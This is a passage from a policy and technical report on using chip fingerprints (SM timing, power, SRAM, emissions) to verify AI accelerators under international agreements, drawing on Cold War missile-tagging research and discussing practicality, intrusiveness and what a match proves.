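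In November 1990, operating staff built tags on samples of missile materials and read them on a workbench, and then on mock-ups in sunlight, indoor light, darkness and cold. From the results, BDM predicted that a wrong tag would pass twice in 100 million comparisons. But the false rejection rate was high, especially in extreme cold. Scores were also generally lower when staff used a different reader for the second reading. Changing the operator had a much smaller effect. Inspectors of accelerators should expect a similar drop in scores if they enroll chips with one probe, driver or server and measure them with another.

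After improving the equipment, BDM took more readings and looked for the best threshold. A threshold score of 20.6 gave a predicted false rejection rate of one in a million and a predicted false acceptance rate of about 3 in 10²². Such errors are too rare to count, so BDM would have had to fit a curve to its scores and extend it far beyond them, as in the earlier test.

Researchers could do the same with distances between GPUs, but the result would be less trustworthy. The crystals in a tag land at random, so there is little reason to expect two tags to be nearly identical. Two H200s, however, may have the same SMs disabled. If the timing program detects which SMs are disabled, such pairs would form a separate group that a curve fitted to 24 GPUs could easily miss.

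#### Using the object's own features

Other projects tried to avoid attaching a tag. The ultrasonic intrinsic tag used the internal structure of the fibre composites in missile casings. A scanner sent sound into a patch of the casing two inches square and recorded the echoes from irregularities in the material. The scan took 30 seconds, and the whole reading, including the comparison, took about ten minutes.

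Hill and colleagues found that echoes from different places were rarely similar enough to confuse. But readings from the same place sometimes differed as much as readings from different places, mainly because operators varied in how accurately they positioned the scanner. Nobody knew how much the echoes would change over the years. The Department of Energy withdrew the method from consideration.

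Research on the idea continued, however. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (2003) reports a blind test in which the laboratory had to identify one item among five inert training devices from ultrasonic readings alone. The laboratory concluded with high confidence that the method could help show that an item was genuine. Five items form only ten pairs, so the test could not have revealed a false match rate of a few per cent. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification* (Good, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) describes a later proof of concept with a phased array, a probe with many small elements, which was meant to make the method easier to use.

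In *Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier* (1995), Palm and De Volpi of Argonne National Laboratory identified an object by the microscopic roughness of its surface. An inspector pressed a strip of softened plastic onto about a square centimetre of the object, peeled it off once it had hardened, and sent it to a laboratory, where an electron microscope was used to compare it with an earlier casting. Palm and De Volpi point out that someone might open the joint of an attached tag and move the tag to another object, whereas a surface has no joint to open. An electrical fingerprint has the same advantage. The inspectors carried no electronics, which reduces worries about spying, but they had to leave the site without an answer. Corrosion could also spoil the surface.

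The technique most similar to electrical fingerprinting used a tag made of several diodes, which responded to a radio signal between 2.7 and 4.0 gigahertz with a pattern of harmonics that differed from tag to tag. It performed poorly because the pattern changed so much with temperature that none of the comparison methods BDM tried could compensate.

#### Would owners accept it?

Some owners may object to any tag on sensitive equipment. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues expect that states might refuse standard tags on nuclear warheads because of worries about safety and intrusiveness, and revisit a design that keeps the tag separate from the warhead. Fingerprinting attaches nothing to the accelerator, which removes part of this objection, but the inspector still has to measure the chip.

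Scale can be an obstacle too. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe covered large numbers of tanks, aircraft and other weapons. In 1991, BDM concluded that tagging a large share of the equipment in active units was impractical and probably impossible to negotiate. It recommended using serial numbers to track most of the equipment that states destroyed or converted. An AI agreement might make a similar compromise by recording every accelerator's serial number and fingerprinting a random sample.

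### Which fingerprint would be practical?

The next table compares how an inspector might use each fingerprint on an accelerator in a working data centre. Most of the times are estimates, because only the timing programs and the power and speed tests have been run on data-centre accelerators.

| Fingerprint | Access needed | Equipment | Measuring time per chip | Downtime | What the owner might expose |
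|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of SMs | Permission to run a program | None, or the inspector's own server | 3 seconds per run | Minutes, or up to an hour with a restart and warm-up | Little, if the owner clears the memory first |
| Power and clock speed | Permission to run a program | None, or a power meter | Minutes | Up to an hour | How well the chips and cooling perform |
| SRAM power-up | Special firmware from the manufacturer | None | Probably seconds | A full power cycle | Data left in memory, and a pattern that could help someone imitate the chip |
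| Path delays | Factory test mode and control of the clock | The manufacturer's test equipment | Unknown | Probably hours | Keys and data in the flip-flops |
| Electromagnetic emissions | The package, probably with its cooler removed | Probe, oscilloscope and special cooler | About 10 minutes for a scan | Hours | Traces of keys and data |

Timing programs are by far the most practical method. If each check took ten minutes of an inspector's time, a sample of 299 chips would take about 50 hours, and several servers could run the program at once. If measuring emissions took two hours per chip, the same sample would take about 600 hours, or 15 days for four teams working ten hours a day. An inspector might therefore run the timing program on the whole sample and measure emissions only from chips that failed it.

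The effect on the owner depends on what the accelerators are doing. If each check stops one server with eight accelerators for an hour, 299 checks use up about 2,400 accelerator-hours, or 0.5% of what a site with 20,000 accelerators provides in a day. But training a large model can take thousands of accelerators working together, and stopping one server may hold up the rest. Baker's cost estimate assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, the site would lose about a day and a half of output to 299 checks. Inspectors could reduce the loss by testing servers between jobs, if the owner could not swap chips while they waited.

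Wasil and colleagues warn that states may see on-site inspections as a threat to their privacy and sovereignty. This concern also favours the timing program, although the least intrusive methods are the easiest to forge. The owner can read the program's code before the visit, confirm that it sends back only a list of numbers, and clear the memory before it runs. The owner would have no comparable way to check everything an inspector's oscilloscope had recorded.

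### What does a match prove?

A match is evidence that the inspector measured the same die that was measured at enrollment. The strength of that evidence depends on the false match rate and on whether the owner could have forged the reading. It also depends on whether the right chip was enrolled, because a substitute that the owner presented at enrollment will match at every later visit.

A match does not show that the rest of the accelerator is unchanged. The timing program would probably give the same result if the owner had replaced a network chip on the board, and it is not designed to detect altered firmware. Some changes to the board or firmware might disturb the fingerprint, but nobody has tested which. A match for one compute die is also weak evidence about the memory, or about the other compute dies in a product such as the B200 or MI300X, unless the program measures them too.

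If an agreement relies on a monitoring circuit built into the compute die, a fingerprint match makes it likely that the circuit is still there, but not that it still works. The owner could remove a monitoring chip that sits separately on the board without changing the accelerator's fingerprint.

Inspectors therefore need other evidence for the other parts. An attestation report can show which firmware the GPU has loaded, if the GPU's key is still secret. A physical tag across the joint between package and board could reveal that someone had separated them. In *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, Tolk proposes using the missile tags to give confidence that nobody has replaced a piece of equipment with a similar one. He says the designers meant the tags to resist copying and transfer even after a determined adversary has had them for years.

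A match also shows only that the chip was present when inspectors measured it. It does not show where the chip was the day before, what it was computing, or whether the owner has other accelerators at an undeclared site. An unbroken seal or continuous video could show that the chip stayed in place between visits. To find undeclared sites, inspectors would need other methods, such as satellite images, purchase records and informants.
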